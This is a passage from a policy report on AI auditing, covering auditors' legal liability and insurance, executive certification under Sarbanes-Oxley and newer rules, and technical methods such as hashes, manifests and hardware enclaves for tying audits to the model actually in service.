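Adding reviewers shrinks the second term but not the first. If γ is 9%, 9% of faults will escape even if the auditor runs 1,000 copies of the model. By contrast, two reviewers that each independently miss 10% of faults would together miss only 1%.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate how often an audit would find and report a fault that the auditee had missed, for the type of fault the audit handles worst. An outside firm that has tamper-evident records but uses the same model family as the auditee would do so 8.9% of the time. An internal team with a different vendor's model, a rule-based checker and better records would do so 51.6% of the time. The comparison suggests that an outside firm is not always better, but the percentages depend on assumed inputs, such as a 60% chance that an internal team reports what it finds. The calculation also leaves out faults that human auditors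 would detect themselves.

The overall grade can also mislead. That internal team fails the proposed minimum of grade 2 on every question for high-risk systems, yet in the model it outperforms an audit that just meets the minimum (45.8%). Auditors should therefore publish all three grades. Even an auditor that doesn't publish them could easily state which AI models it used, but the Illinois list of report contents doesn't clearly require this.

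### Whom an auditor owes a duty of care

A careless auditor can be liable to its client for breach of contract or negligence. But an AI auditor's client is the developer, which may already have known about the problem. The largest losses are likely to fall on customers, investors or members of the public, and American courts have been reluctant to let such third parties sue the auditor.

The leading case is *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931). The accountants Touche, Niven & Co. certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer and supplied 32 copies, knowing the company would show them to lenders. The importer appeared to be worth about $1 million but was insolvent. A lender called Ultramares relied on the certificate, lost its money and sued. New York's highest court rejected the negligence claim because it would expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate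 time to an indeterminate class". It allowed the fraud claim to proceed, and held that a sufficiently careless audit could be evidence of fraud.

Section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), an influential summary of US law, is somewhat broader. A professional who carelessly supplies false information can be liable to a limited group of people whom the professional intends to guide, or knows the client intends to guide. Those people must have relied on the information in the kind of transaction the professional had in mind.

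California adopted this approach in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992). Arthur Young had given clean opinions on the accounts of Osborne Computer, which went bankrupt in 1983, and a jury found the auditor negligent. The state supreme court overturned the investors' award. It held that an auditor owes a general duty of care only to its client, although the limited group described in section 552 can sue for negligent misrepresentation. The court reasoned that an auditor's liability could otherwise far exceed its fault, that lenders and investors can protect themselves by contract, and that broader liability might reduce the supply of audits rather than improve their quality.

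Under these rules, an insurer could probably sue the auditor of the 240 updates if the auditor knew that the insurer would use the audit report to price the developer's policy, but a business that read a summary on the developer's website probably could not. Section 552 makes an exception for people with a public duty to supply information, who can be liable to everyone the duty is meant to protect. A plaintiff might argue that a compulsory AI audit creates such a duty, but in Illinois the duty to publish falls on the developer.

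Legislatures can widen auditors' liability. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue the accountants who certified the accounts in the offering documents, and the accountants must then show that they investigated reasonably. None of the AI audit laws in Illinois or California gives the public a comparable right against auditors.

All these cases concern financial loss, and courts are more willing to protect people from physical injury. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. Someone injured in an AI-assisted attack might use this reasoning against an auditor. The victim would still have to prove that a careful audit would have prevented the attack, which is difficult when a criminal chose to misuse the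 model.

### Breast implants and the Brumadinho dam

Two disasters show how the law treats certifiers when people are hurt. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women received its implants before French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, was the notified body for PIP's quality system. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested.

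A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that checking delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, inspect products or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. Germany's highest civil court then dismissed Schmitt's claim, though in 2020 it accepted that patients could in principle sue a notified body that neglected its duties. French courts issued conflicting judgments for years before a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021 in a case involving about 2,700 women.

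The EU has since made unannounced audits of medical device manufacturers compulsory. For AI auditors, the case shows the risk of relying on announced visits and documents the company selects. The log of what reached users is the AI equivalent of the silicone invoices.

In the Brazilian case, the certifier had more direct evidence of the danger. On 25 January 2019, a mining-waste dam near Brumadinho collapsed and killed 270 people. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a separate German company, had declared the dam stable in 2018. Its engineers had calculated a safety factor of 1.09 against the waste suddenly turning liquid, while experts advising the mine's owner, Vale, had recommended at least 1.3. Prosecutors said that Vale had dropped an earlier consultant that would not certify the dam, and that TÜV SÜD's staff feared losing other work if they refused too.

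Vale agreed in 2021 to pay about $7 billion in reparations. Brazilian prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide in 2020, five of them from TÜV SÜD, and victims' families sued TÜV SÜD in Munich. TÜV SÜD denied legal responsibility. Five years after the dam collapse, neither case had reached a verdict, so the threat of liability had produced little compensation from TÜV SÜD and no settled rule for other certifiers.

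Brumadinho is the closer parallel to an AI audit, because in both the auditor must judge whether a margin of safety is wide enough, and the client can seek another auditor who will sign. Requiring developers to disclose every auditor they dismissed, and why, would make such shopping easier to spot. California's laws don't require this disclosure, and it isn't among the seven items in an Illinois report.

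### Insuring AI auditors

Accountants, engineers and certifiers routinely buy professional liability insurance. AI auditors could probably insure against ordinary mistakes, such as a leaked trade secret or a careless report that costs an identifiable customer $5 million. Catastrophes would be harder to insure against. Under the Illinois act, a catastrophic risk can involve more than $1 billion in property damage. A moderately thorough audit costs about $1 million, so even a one-in-1,000 chance of a $1 billion judgment against the auditor would mean an expected loss equal to the entire fee.

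Insurers also have little historical data for estimating that chance, and several losses may occur at once. An auditor that uses the same weak test for several developers could face claims from all of them after one new attack method becomes public.

One solution is to cap auditors' liability. Germany, for example, limits what an auditor of a listed company owes for ordinary negligence to €16 million per audit, but sets no limit for deliberate misconduct. A cap makes insurance premiums affordable and leaves victims to recover the rest from the developer, which usually has more money and more control over the risk. If the cap is too low, though, auditors may accept occasional payouts rather than audit more carefully.

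The EU's AI Act already requires notified bodies to carry appropriate liability insurance, unless their member state accepts the liability or does the assessments itself. California's two laws have no insurance requirement. Compulsory insurance would give injured people someone to collect from and insurers a reason to examine an auditor's methods before a disaster. Insurers could charge careless audit firms more or refuse to cover them, provided the auditor bears part of any loss and the policy excludes fraud.

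## Signed statements and the liability of those who sign

Someone at the developer usually knows sooner than any auditor whether the 240 updates were tested. A law can require that person, or that person's boss, to sign a statement saying whether they were.

A signature turns a company's general assurance into a claim by a named person on a particular date. Suppose the chief executive signs a statement on 15 January that every update passed its misuse tests before release. If investigators later find an email from 9 January warning the executive that one update had skipped its tests, the dates show that the executive was warned before signing. The signature is also evidence that the executive had notice of the duty, which weakens a defence that nobody had explained the responsibility. If the executive signs without checking, the signature does not make the claim more likely to be true.

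### What the wording promises

Suppose one of the 240 updates went out untested and the chief executive does not know. Whether the signed statement is false depends on a few words:

| Wording | Is the statement false? | What an investigator has to show |
|---|---|---|
| "All 240 updates passed" | Yes | The missing test |
| "To my knowledge, all 240 updates passed" | No | That the executive knew about the missing test |
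| "After reasonable inquiry, I believe that all 240 updates passed" | Yes, if the executive made no reasonable inquiry | What the executive checked before signing |
| "The updates passed in all material respects" | Only if the untested update was important | What that update could have done |

The qualifier "to my knowledge" protects honest people from liability for things they could not have found out, but it also rewards executives who avoid asking. US law limits this a little. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court treated people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, a test that does not cover executives who are merely incurious.

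When a statement must be made "after reasonable inquiry", the signer no longer benefits from not asking questions. Factory officials in the United States already sign air-pollution permit documents on the basis of "information and belief formed after reasonable inquiry". How much inquiry is reasonable depends on how hard the check would be. Comparing the release log with the test records is quick, so a chief executive who never asked for the comparison would have trouble defending the signature.

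A signed statement about a long report needs the qualifier "in all material respects" because such a report will always contain small errors. AI has no accepted standard for what is material, so the statement should define the term, for instance by counting any untested change to the model's weights or safety filters as material.

Signing under penalty of perjury raises the legal risk of lying without changing what the signer promises. Federal perjury carries up to five years in prison, but only for someone who willfully states something material without believing it to be true. California's Penal Code goes a little further and treats an unqualified statement of something the signer does not know to be true as equivalent to a knowing falsehood. An honest but mistaken belief is still a defence, but an executive who signs "true and correct" with no idea whether the statement is true is more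 exposed to liability.

### Sections 302 and 906 of Sarbanes-Oxley

Section 302, codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, directs the SEC to make chief executives and chief financial officers certify each annual and quarterly report. The officers state that:

- they have reviewed the report;
- based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission;
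- based on their knowledge, the financial information fairly presents the company's condition in all material respects;
- they are responsible for internal controls, have designed them so that material information reaches the officers, and have recently evaluated them;
- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious control problems and about any fraud, however small, involving management or other employees with a significant role in those controls;
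- they have indicated whether the controls changed significantly after the evaluation.

The fourth statement makes up for much of the weakness of "based on their knowledge". An officer who claims not to have known that a figure was false has to explain why the controls they designed, evaluated and signed for did not detect it.

Lawyers disagree about how much fault section 302 requires. *SOX 302 Certifications* (2020), by the law firm Carter Ledyard & Milburn, interprets it as implying strict liability, which means the SEC need not prove any fault. *Unflexed Muscle* (2025), a CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of a law review article, says it covers negligent as well as intentional conduct. Under either interpretation, the SEC can bring a civil case without proving that the officer lied. The first statement is probably the easiest to bring a case over, because officers always know whether they have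 reviewed a report. Posner's *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications* describes a complaint in which the SEC alleged that a chief executive had signed without reading either the filing or the certification.

Section 906, the criminal provision, appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. It requires the same two officers to certify that each periodic report with financial statements fully complies with the reporting law and fairly presents the company's condition "in all material respects". The certificate omits the qualifier "to my knowledge" because the offence itself requires knowledge. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet these requirements faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison. If the officer does so willfully, the maximum is $5 million and 20 years. The section does not define "willfully", which in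 criminal law usually means knowing that one's conduct is unlawful.

Neither penalty applies to an officer who signs carelessly. A law student's comment, *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, argued for criminalising recklessness as well, but Congress has not done so. Section 906 also sets no penalty for refusing to certify. The Justice Department took the view in a letter that existing criminal provisions allowed it to prosecute executives who refused. Biden (2003) put the letter before the Senate in *Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*.

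### How executives protect themselves

Defence lawyers responded quickly. Business Crimes Bulletin had published *How CEOs, CFOs Can Avoid Criminal Exposure Under Sarbanes-Oxley Certification Provisions* (2002) by October 2002, less than three months after the act became law.

Chief executives usually protect themselves with a chain of sub-certifications. Before the chief executive signs, division heads sign internal statements that their figures are right and that they have reported every problem they know of. The division heads collect similar statements from the managers below them. At an AI developer, the release manager might certify that the log lists everything that reached users, the head of testing that nobody deleted a failed result, and the head of security that nobody bypassed the release software.

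A chain of signed statements from managers can give the chief executive better information as well as legal protection. A test manager's refusal to sign warns the chief executive of a problem that might not have appeared in a routine status report. But errors also accumulate along the chain. If 20 managers each have a 99% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99^20, or about 82%. And if every manager adds "to my knowledge", the chief executive may be relying on 20 people who made no inquiries.

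Sub-certifications can also shift blame from senior executives to the people below them. In October 2023 the SEC sued the software company SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, over statements about the company's defences before a major hack. It alleged that Brown had signed sub-certifications that senior executives relied on for their own Sarbanes-Oxley certificates, but it did not sue those executives. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

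### How often anyone is punished

Prosecutors have rarely used section 906. An exact count is difficult because they normally add the charge to a larger fraud case, but the known cases are few enough for commentators to discuss one by one. Madigan, in *SOX*, found that only a handful of cases under any part of the act had reached court in its first four years.

The best-known prosecution, over fraud at the Alabama hospital company HealthSouth, failed. HealthSouth had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Two former finance executives, William Owens and Weston Smith, pleaded guilty in 2003 to offences that included false certification. Prosecutors then charged the founder and former chief executive, Richard Scrushy. New England Biz Law Update (2005) calls this the first attempt to convict a chief executive under section 906. Several former finance chiefs testified that Scrushy had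 known of the fraud. Scrushy denied it, and in June 2005 a jury acquitted him on all 36 counts.

The acquittal reveals little about section 906 itself. Jurors had to work through a 37-page verdict form, and *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*, in The New York Sun, reports lawyers' view that a jury convinced that Scrushy knew of the fraud would naturally have convicted on the certificate too. The charge therefore adds little, because evidence strong enough to prove that an executive knowingly signed a false report will usually also prove ordinary securities fraud. In 2009, an Alabama judge applying the lower standard of proof in civil cases found Scrushy liable to shareholders for about $2.9 billion.

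Longer maximum sentences would not help much. The sentencing rules already allow very long terms, and *The Limits of Individual Prosecutions in Deterring Corporate Fraud* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) found that, in major corporate cases against individuals, prosecutors mostly fail to win convictions or keep them on appeal.

Section 302 should be easier to enforce, but the SEC rarely enforces it. The agency brought fewer than two dozen actions over false certifications from 2020 to 2024, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog, although it filed 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal year 2023 alone. It has never brought a case solely over a negligent certification, and it has apparently brought only one solely over a knowingly false certification. Most of the defendants ran small companies. *Unflexed Muscle* (Steinberg and Steinberg, 2025) calls enforcement against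 executives of S&P 500 companies "nearly nonexistent".

The low number of cases may partly reflect the law's success, since executives who correct a report before signing it don't appear in the statistics. The figures cannot distinguish that effect from neglect. But they suggest that the chief executive of a very large AI company would have little reason to fear a copy of section 302 enforced in the same way.

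### Three newer certification rules

Regulators have since used signed statements for cybersecurity, privacy and software, which are closer to AI safety than accounts are:

| | New York financial cybersecurity rule | California privacy rules | Federal secure-software form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The highest-ranking executive and the head of information security | A senior executive directly responsible for compliance | The chief executive or an authorised employee |
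| What they state | The company materially complied during the previous year | The company completed its audit or risk assessment, and the information submitted is true | The software's maker follows listed security practices |
| If they cannot state it | They sign an admission and a timetable for repairs | The rules offer no alternative statement | The maker submits a plan for closing the gaps |
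| Position in December 2026 | In force | In force, with the first filings due in April 2028 | Optional for each agency since January 2026 |

New York's rule, 23 NYCRR 500.17, covers banks, insurers and other firms licensed by the state's Department of Financial Services. Its first version let a firm certify "to the best of" the signer's knowledge that its cybersecurity programme complied on a given date. Since the department rewrote the rule in 2023, signers have had to certify compliance for a whole year and base the certificate on data and documents sufficient to demonstrate it, which the firm must keep for five years. A signer who certifies without that evidence therefore breaches the rule even if the firm complied. Firms can also admit non-compliance instead of certifying, which matters because executives who can only sign or refuse are under pressure to sign.

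The department has acted on false certificates several times. In April 2021 National Securities Corporation, a broker, agreed to pay $3 million. It had certified compliance for 2019 without fully introducing multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and had suffered four breaches in three years. In August 2022 the cryptocurrency arm of the trading company Robinhood agreed to pay $30 million over failures that included weak controls against money laundering and hacking and improper certificates for 2019. The department penalized the companies, not the signers. Both cases settled, so no court tested the department's reading of the rule.

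New York penalized Robinhood over its compliance certificate without proving that anyone lied. The state's examiners can enter a licensed firm and compare its certificate with its systems, and the Robinhood case began with a routine examination. Illinois has no comparable inspectors for AI developers.

California's privacy rules took effect on 1 January 2026 and apply directly to some uses of AI. A business must assess the risks before it uses automated technology to make significant decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Larger businesses, and those that trade heavily in personal data, must also have yearly cybersecurity audits. An executive signs for each risk assessment and each audit under penalty of perjury. For an audit, the executive also declares that the business did not try to influence the auditor. The auditor signs a separate statement that the review was independent and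 did not rely primarily on management's assertions.

The federal form followed a 2021 executive order on cybersecurity. Agencies had to collect it from makers of critical software starting in June 2024, and from makers of most other software they used starting in September 2024. The form carried a warning that a willfully false statement could break the federal law against lying to the government. A company could submit an assessment by an approved outside assessor instead of its own statement.

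On 23 January 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget withdrew the government-wide requirement. The Office called the process unproven and burdensome, and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security and failed to address insecure hardware. Agencies may still ask for the form if they judge that the risk justifies it. The mandate lasted about 19 months, too short a time to show whether it made software safer or whether prosecutors would have pursued false forms. Its main weakness was probably that agencies had few means of checking the forms they received.

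### Who signs under AI law

AI laws in Illinois, California and the European Union differ in who signs and what the signature covers. In Illinois, the lead auditor signs to certify the audit's results. In California, under AB 1405, the registered auditor gives the auditee a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law's requirements, according to CalMatters. This statement is narrower than the Illinois certification because an auditor can follow every required step and still reach the wrong result. In the EU, the declaration of conformity must give the name and function of the person who signs it on behalf of the provider, which bears the responsibility.

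Illinois does not require any officer of an AI developer to sign a statement that its models are safe. Starting in 2027, developers must file a yearly disclosure statement, with a penalty of $1,000 a day for false information they fail to correct. The state agency chooses the statement's form and could presumably require a signature, but the statement covers only the developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The contact person answers the state's questions but does not attest to a model's safety.

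The act still forbids the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. But without a signature, the attorney general would have to work out who at the company believed what, and the company could argue that every executive acted in good faith on what they had heard. The act also penalizes only the developer, so an executive who approved a false statement could be reprimanded or fired but not fined under the act.

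Two other provisions partly fill the gap. The developer must, at least every quarter, share its staff's anonymous safety reports with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report. An executive who has received such a report has had notice, whether or not they signed anything. Under the act, auditors must also follow generally accepted auditing standards, and financial auditors routinely require a letter from management confirming that it has handed over all relevant records. An Illinois auditor could reasonably require the same letter and refuse to give a clean opinion without it. A court might see this letter, though the public probably never would.

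### Personal certification for AI executives

*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI*, a February 2026 proposal, would go further and make individuals certify AI companies' claims. It argues that the industry resembles corporate accounting before 2002, because companies know far more than their users, profit from optimistic claims and report on themselves. It would copy four parts of the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act: personal certification, independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls. It would also add a duty to disclose features that make a chatbot seem human, and bar companies from shifting blame to an AI system by treating it as a legal person.

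The comparison with accounting holds better for the incentives than for the measurements. Accountants can usually agree on whether a company received $3 million in March, but engineers may disagree about whether a model is ready for release. A certificate of readiness would therefore be close to an opinion, and it is difficult to prosecute someone for signing an opinion because the prosecutor has to show that the signer did not hold it.

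Personal certification may create scapegoats. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, the Justice Department charged one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him. The law professor Samuel Buell told Corporate Crime Reporter that it was then difficult to see how prosecutors could move higher in the company (*Duke Law Professor Samuel Buell on the Limits of Individual Prosecutions*). An AI developer might likewise appoint a "chief safety officer" who signs every statement but has no control over what the company does. Sarbanes-Oxley and New York's rule reduce this risk by requiring the top executive to sign, while the federal software form allowed a designee. A good AI rule would probably require signatures from both the chief executive and whoever has the power to stop a release.

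Personal liability would also encourage defensive wording. The SEC prescribes the text of the section 302 certificate, so an officer can't soften it, but a developer that writes its own safety framework can soften the promises its executive certifies. It could replace "We test every update for misuse" with "we test updates where appropriate", which the executive can safely sign every year. A fixed certificate therefore also needs fixed minimum criteria for the framework. Even then, a signature may reassure people too much. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore theorise that companies subject to Sarbanes-Oxley may be partly shielded from the consequences of violating it, because the stricter standards make them look more trustworthy.

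The most serious difficulty is that nobody can know how a model will behave in every conversation. A chief executive who certified that a model "will not help build a weapon" would be guessing, and a law that punished wrong guesses would drive away careful people first. But this is an objection to one kind of certificate. Financial officers do not certify next year's profits either. An AI executive could sign for past events and for disclosure:

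- I have compared the release log with the test records for the year.
- The log includes changes to the model's instructions, filters and tools.
- Each of the 240 updates has a passing result dated before its release, except the six listed here.
- I have told the auditor about every failed test and every safety warning that reached me.

An executive can check each of these sentences before signing, and an investigator can later establish whether any of them was false. The executive would still have to trust that the files named in the test records were the ones running when people used the product.

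## Tying a signed statement to the system in use

An audit covers the version of a model that the auditor tested, but customers use whatever version the developer's servers are running. If a developer releases 240 updates a year, customers may be using update 150 by the time anyone signs a statement about update 147. Even on the day of the test, an outsider usually can't confirm that the tested version is the one customers are using.

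*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Seven published numerical safety results, but none let an outsider verify that the system answering a request was the one that produced those results. The model name returned with an answer is weak evidence, because the company supplies it. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while it changed the underlying model across ten documented releases. Only Anthropic's safety documents named a fixed version that customers could request, but some of its dangerous-capability scores were the highest from several internal versions, so they may not belong to the named version.

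One person scored the nine companies from public documents and ordinary customer access, so private arrangements with auditors would not appear in the results. Six of the nine had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way, which discourages outsiders from looking for changes.

### Hashes, signatures, timestamps and logs

The fingerprint that the release gate records for each update is a cryptographic hash. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. To find another file with the same hash as the tested weights, someone would have to try about 2^256 files. A developer that prepared a matching pair in advance, one file to test and one to serve, would still need about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make. An auditor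 can also publish the hash without revealing the weights.

A digital signature shows who issued a file. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature for a given file, and anyone with the public key can check that signature. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly that file, but the file's contents may be false, and someone may have stolen the key.

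To create a trusted timestamp, an outside service receives a file's hash, adds the time and signs both. This proves the file existed by then. A developer that gets a timestamp for every test result can't create missing records in December and date them March, though it could still record a false result in March.

In a hash-chained log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If an engineer alters the record for update 100, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 101. The engineer could recalculate entries 101 to 240 and produce a consistent false log, so someone outside the company has to hold a recent hash. An auditor that receives the latest hash every Monday can detect any later change to the entries it covers. Many logs also use a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one remains. The developer can prove that update 147 is in a log of 240 entries by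 supplying eight other hashes, without showing the other entries. Eight are enough because eight rounds of pairing can cover up to 2^8, or 256, entries.

### From a weights hash to a manifest

Suppose the auditor records the hash of update 147's weights in March and tests the model. In April the developer shortens the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. In May it loosens a safety filter, lets the model run programs and connects it to a new collection of documents. In June, while update 147 is still in use, the auditor visits the developer's data centre, hashes the weights on a server and gets the same hash. The match shows that the weights are identical, but the comparison would miss all four changes.

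The same weights can also behave differently across regions, customer groups and price tiers, as *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) points out. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to OpenAI's GPT-5 models by default, while OpenAI's own service for developers does not.

The auditor therefore needs a manifest, a list of everything that shapes the model's answers with a hash or version number for each item. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends recording most of these items when a model goes into use, along with who can change them. A manifest for update 147 might look like this:

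| Part of the system | What the manifest records | A change it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of the exact files served, including their numerical precision | The developer serves a cheaper, compressed copy |
| System prompt | Hash of the fixed text and a list of fields that vary, such as the date | Someone deletes an instruction to refuse certain requests |
| Safety filters | Hash of each filter and its threshold | A filter starts to let more requests through |
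| Tools | Versions and permissions | The model can now run programs |
| Retrieval data | Hash of the document collection | New documents contain dangerous instructions |
| Generation settings | Randomness, length limits and time allowed for reasoning | The model reasons for less time before answering |
| Routing | Rules for which model answers which customer | Some customers get an untested model |

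The developer then hashes the whole manifest, and the auditor's signed statement refers to that hash. Some parts of a system cannot be hashed. If a model searches the live web, for example, the manifest can only record the search tool and its settings.

A hash also can't show whether a change matters, since correcting a typo in the system prompt breaks the match just as new weights do. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) advises organisations that rely on another company's model to treat any changed fingerprint as a reason for a new audit. This developer makes 240 updates and 70 other changes a year, so that would mean 310 audits a year.

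Abraham and Bucknall propose graded responses instead. The developer would disclose every changed component within a fixed period, update its documentation if the model's behavior on a large set of prompts drifted past a threshold, and repeat the full evaluation if the model's abilities or refusals changed substantially. Because the developer might tune the model to behave consistently on the chosen prompts, Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or giving outside testers secret ones.

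Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, already identifies each version by a hash and keeps old versions available. This shows that fixed versions are practical in a commercial service. But a customer who can't see the server still has to trust Replicate to run the version it names.

### Hardware attestation

A trusted execution environment, often called an enclave, is a protected part of a computer that runs software in encrypted memory. The hardware is designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what happens inside. Hardware attestation is a cryptographically signed report from the chip on which code and data it has loaded. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which an auditor or customer could follow like this:

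1. The customer sends the enclave a nonce, a random number used only once.
2. The chip takes a "measurement", a hash of the software and settings that the enclave loaded at the start.
3. The chip signs the measurement and the nonce with a secret key.
4. The customer checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the measurement with the value that an auditor published.

The nonce prevents the developer from replaying an old report from a compliant machine. The measurement normally covers only what the enclave loaded when it started. If the weights are loaded later, the measured software has to hash them and include the hash in a new report. It can do the same with a manifest.

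If nobody has examined the software, a matching measurement proves only that an unknown program is running. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes security standards, explains in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that a software hash becomes meaningful once it is tied to something like an audit. The group adds that a failed check must have consequences, such as refusing the machine access to data; otherwise, the reports go unread.

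Hardware attestation also moves trust to the chip maker. Cloud companies increasingly make their own chips, which removes the separation between maker and operator that made collusion less likely. A developer that designed the chip, ran the data centre and trained the model would be checking itself.

### How Attestable Audits works

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a test for a developer and an auditor that don't trust each other. The developer wants to keep its weights secret, and the auditor its questions. The procedure has seven steps:

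1. The auditor and a regulator agree on a test program and a set of questions.
2. An enclave starts from software that anyone can inspect and creates a new encryption key. The chip signs a report covering the software and the key.
3. The developer and the auditor check the report. The developer then uploads its encrypted weights, and the auditor uploads its encrypted program and questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
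4. The enclave hashes both uploads, runs the test and releases a single overall score.
5. The chip signs a record linking the hash of the weights, the hash of the test and the score. The enclave publishes this record in a public log.
6. When the model goes into service, another enclave retrieves the record and loads the developer's model. If the hash differs from the audited one, the enclave shuts down.
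7. A user sends an encrypted question and receives an answer with a signed report that links the model, the question, the answer and the audit score.

The user can therefore check that the audited model produced the answer, without seeing the weights or the test. If the answer is dangerous, the user can give the signed report to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and tested a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They ran 500 prompts on each of three standard tests, covering multiple-choice knowledge, summaries and toxic answers:

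| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct multiple-choice answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor with the same number of cores and, by the prices in the table, about 48 times as much as a GPU. The figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU that Schnabl and colleagues give is for the ordinary processor.

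Suppose an auditor sends 3,000 misuse prompts and each uses 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Running them in the enclave would cost about $35 and take nearly four days, compared with 50 minutes on the GPU. Repeating the test for all 240 updates would cost about $8,400, far less than the $1 million price of a moderately thorough audit. It would take almost two and a half years on one machine, so the auditor would need many. A frontier model is also far larger than the one in the prototype.

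Newer hardware has removed most of this penalty. The prototype ran on ordinary processors because its enclaves didn't support GPUs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the overhead of Nvidia's protected GPUs at under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion.

Larger models need several GPUs working together, which the protected GPUs of 2025 did not allow. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran a model with 229 billion parameters on the same server with the protection on and off. The protection reduced speed by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. Standard software not set up for the protection ran 30% to 40% slower in some cases. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field. They measured the protection's effect on speed and did not test whether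 it resists attack.

An enclave does not always protect what runs inside it. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that watch an enclave's encrypted memory to extract secrets, interrupt the enclave at chosen moments, or give the processor false information about where data is stored. An auditor could run the same test on chips from several makers, so that a flaw in one would not discredit the result. But the developer would then have to put its weights on every chip, and a flaw in any one of them would be enough to leak the weights.

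Even if the hardware works perfectly, the signed record proves only that this test program ran on this model and produced this score. The chip would also sign a perfect score on a one-question test. In the prototype, a separate AI model decided which answers were toxic, so its mistakes became part of the signed result. Someone still has to judge whether the test was hard enough and whether a 2.4% rate of toxic answers is acceptable.

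The score also applies only to the exact version audited. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, a developer can compress a model inside an enclave, audit the compressed copy and serve the original, with a signed record linking the two. The record proves that the copy was made from the original, but the two can behave differently. Compression accounts for part of the gap between 51.4% and 58.9% in the table.

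*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) extends the idea to safeguards, using hardware attestation to prove that an AI agent's guardrail, or safety check, ran. This would help show that the filters listed in a manifest were running, although a guardrail can run every time and still miss an attack.

### Signing models and their answers

Developers can already sign model files with Sigstore, an open-source signing system. A company that downloads a signed model can confirm that nobody altered it on the way. The signature covers the stored file but not what a server later does with it.

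*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records running from the training data to each answer. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. This version has a single author, has no endorsement as a standard and expired on 2 October 2026.

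The chain has five records, each containing the hash of an earlier one:

1. The training data, as the root of a Merkle tree of all documents.
2. The weights, as one hash or a Merkle tree of the model's layers.
3. Any compressed copy, with the size of the errors that compression introduced in each layer.
4. The deployment, which connects a signing key to particular weights and can include a hardware attestation.
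5. Each answer, signed together with the time, a nonce and optionally a hash of the user's request.

A customer could keep the last record and later prove how the developer's system answered a given request. The developer could not plausibly deny it unless someone had stolen the key. Sharif proposes that developers replace the keys that sign answers at least monthly, to limit the damage from a theft.

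The draft has the same weakness as the auditor's first comparison. Its deployment record has fields for the weights, the signing key and the hardware, but none for the system prompt, filters, tools or retrieval data. A developer could therefore loosen a filter without invalidating any signature. Adding the hash of a full manifest to the record would fix this fairly easily.

Because the developer also controls the signing keys, a record that all training documents are licensed is still the developer's own claim, even with a valid signature. Only the hardware attestation gives an outsider separate evidence of what is running.

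### Proofs that don't depend on the chip

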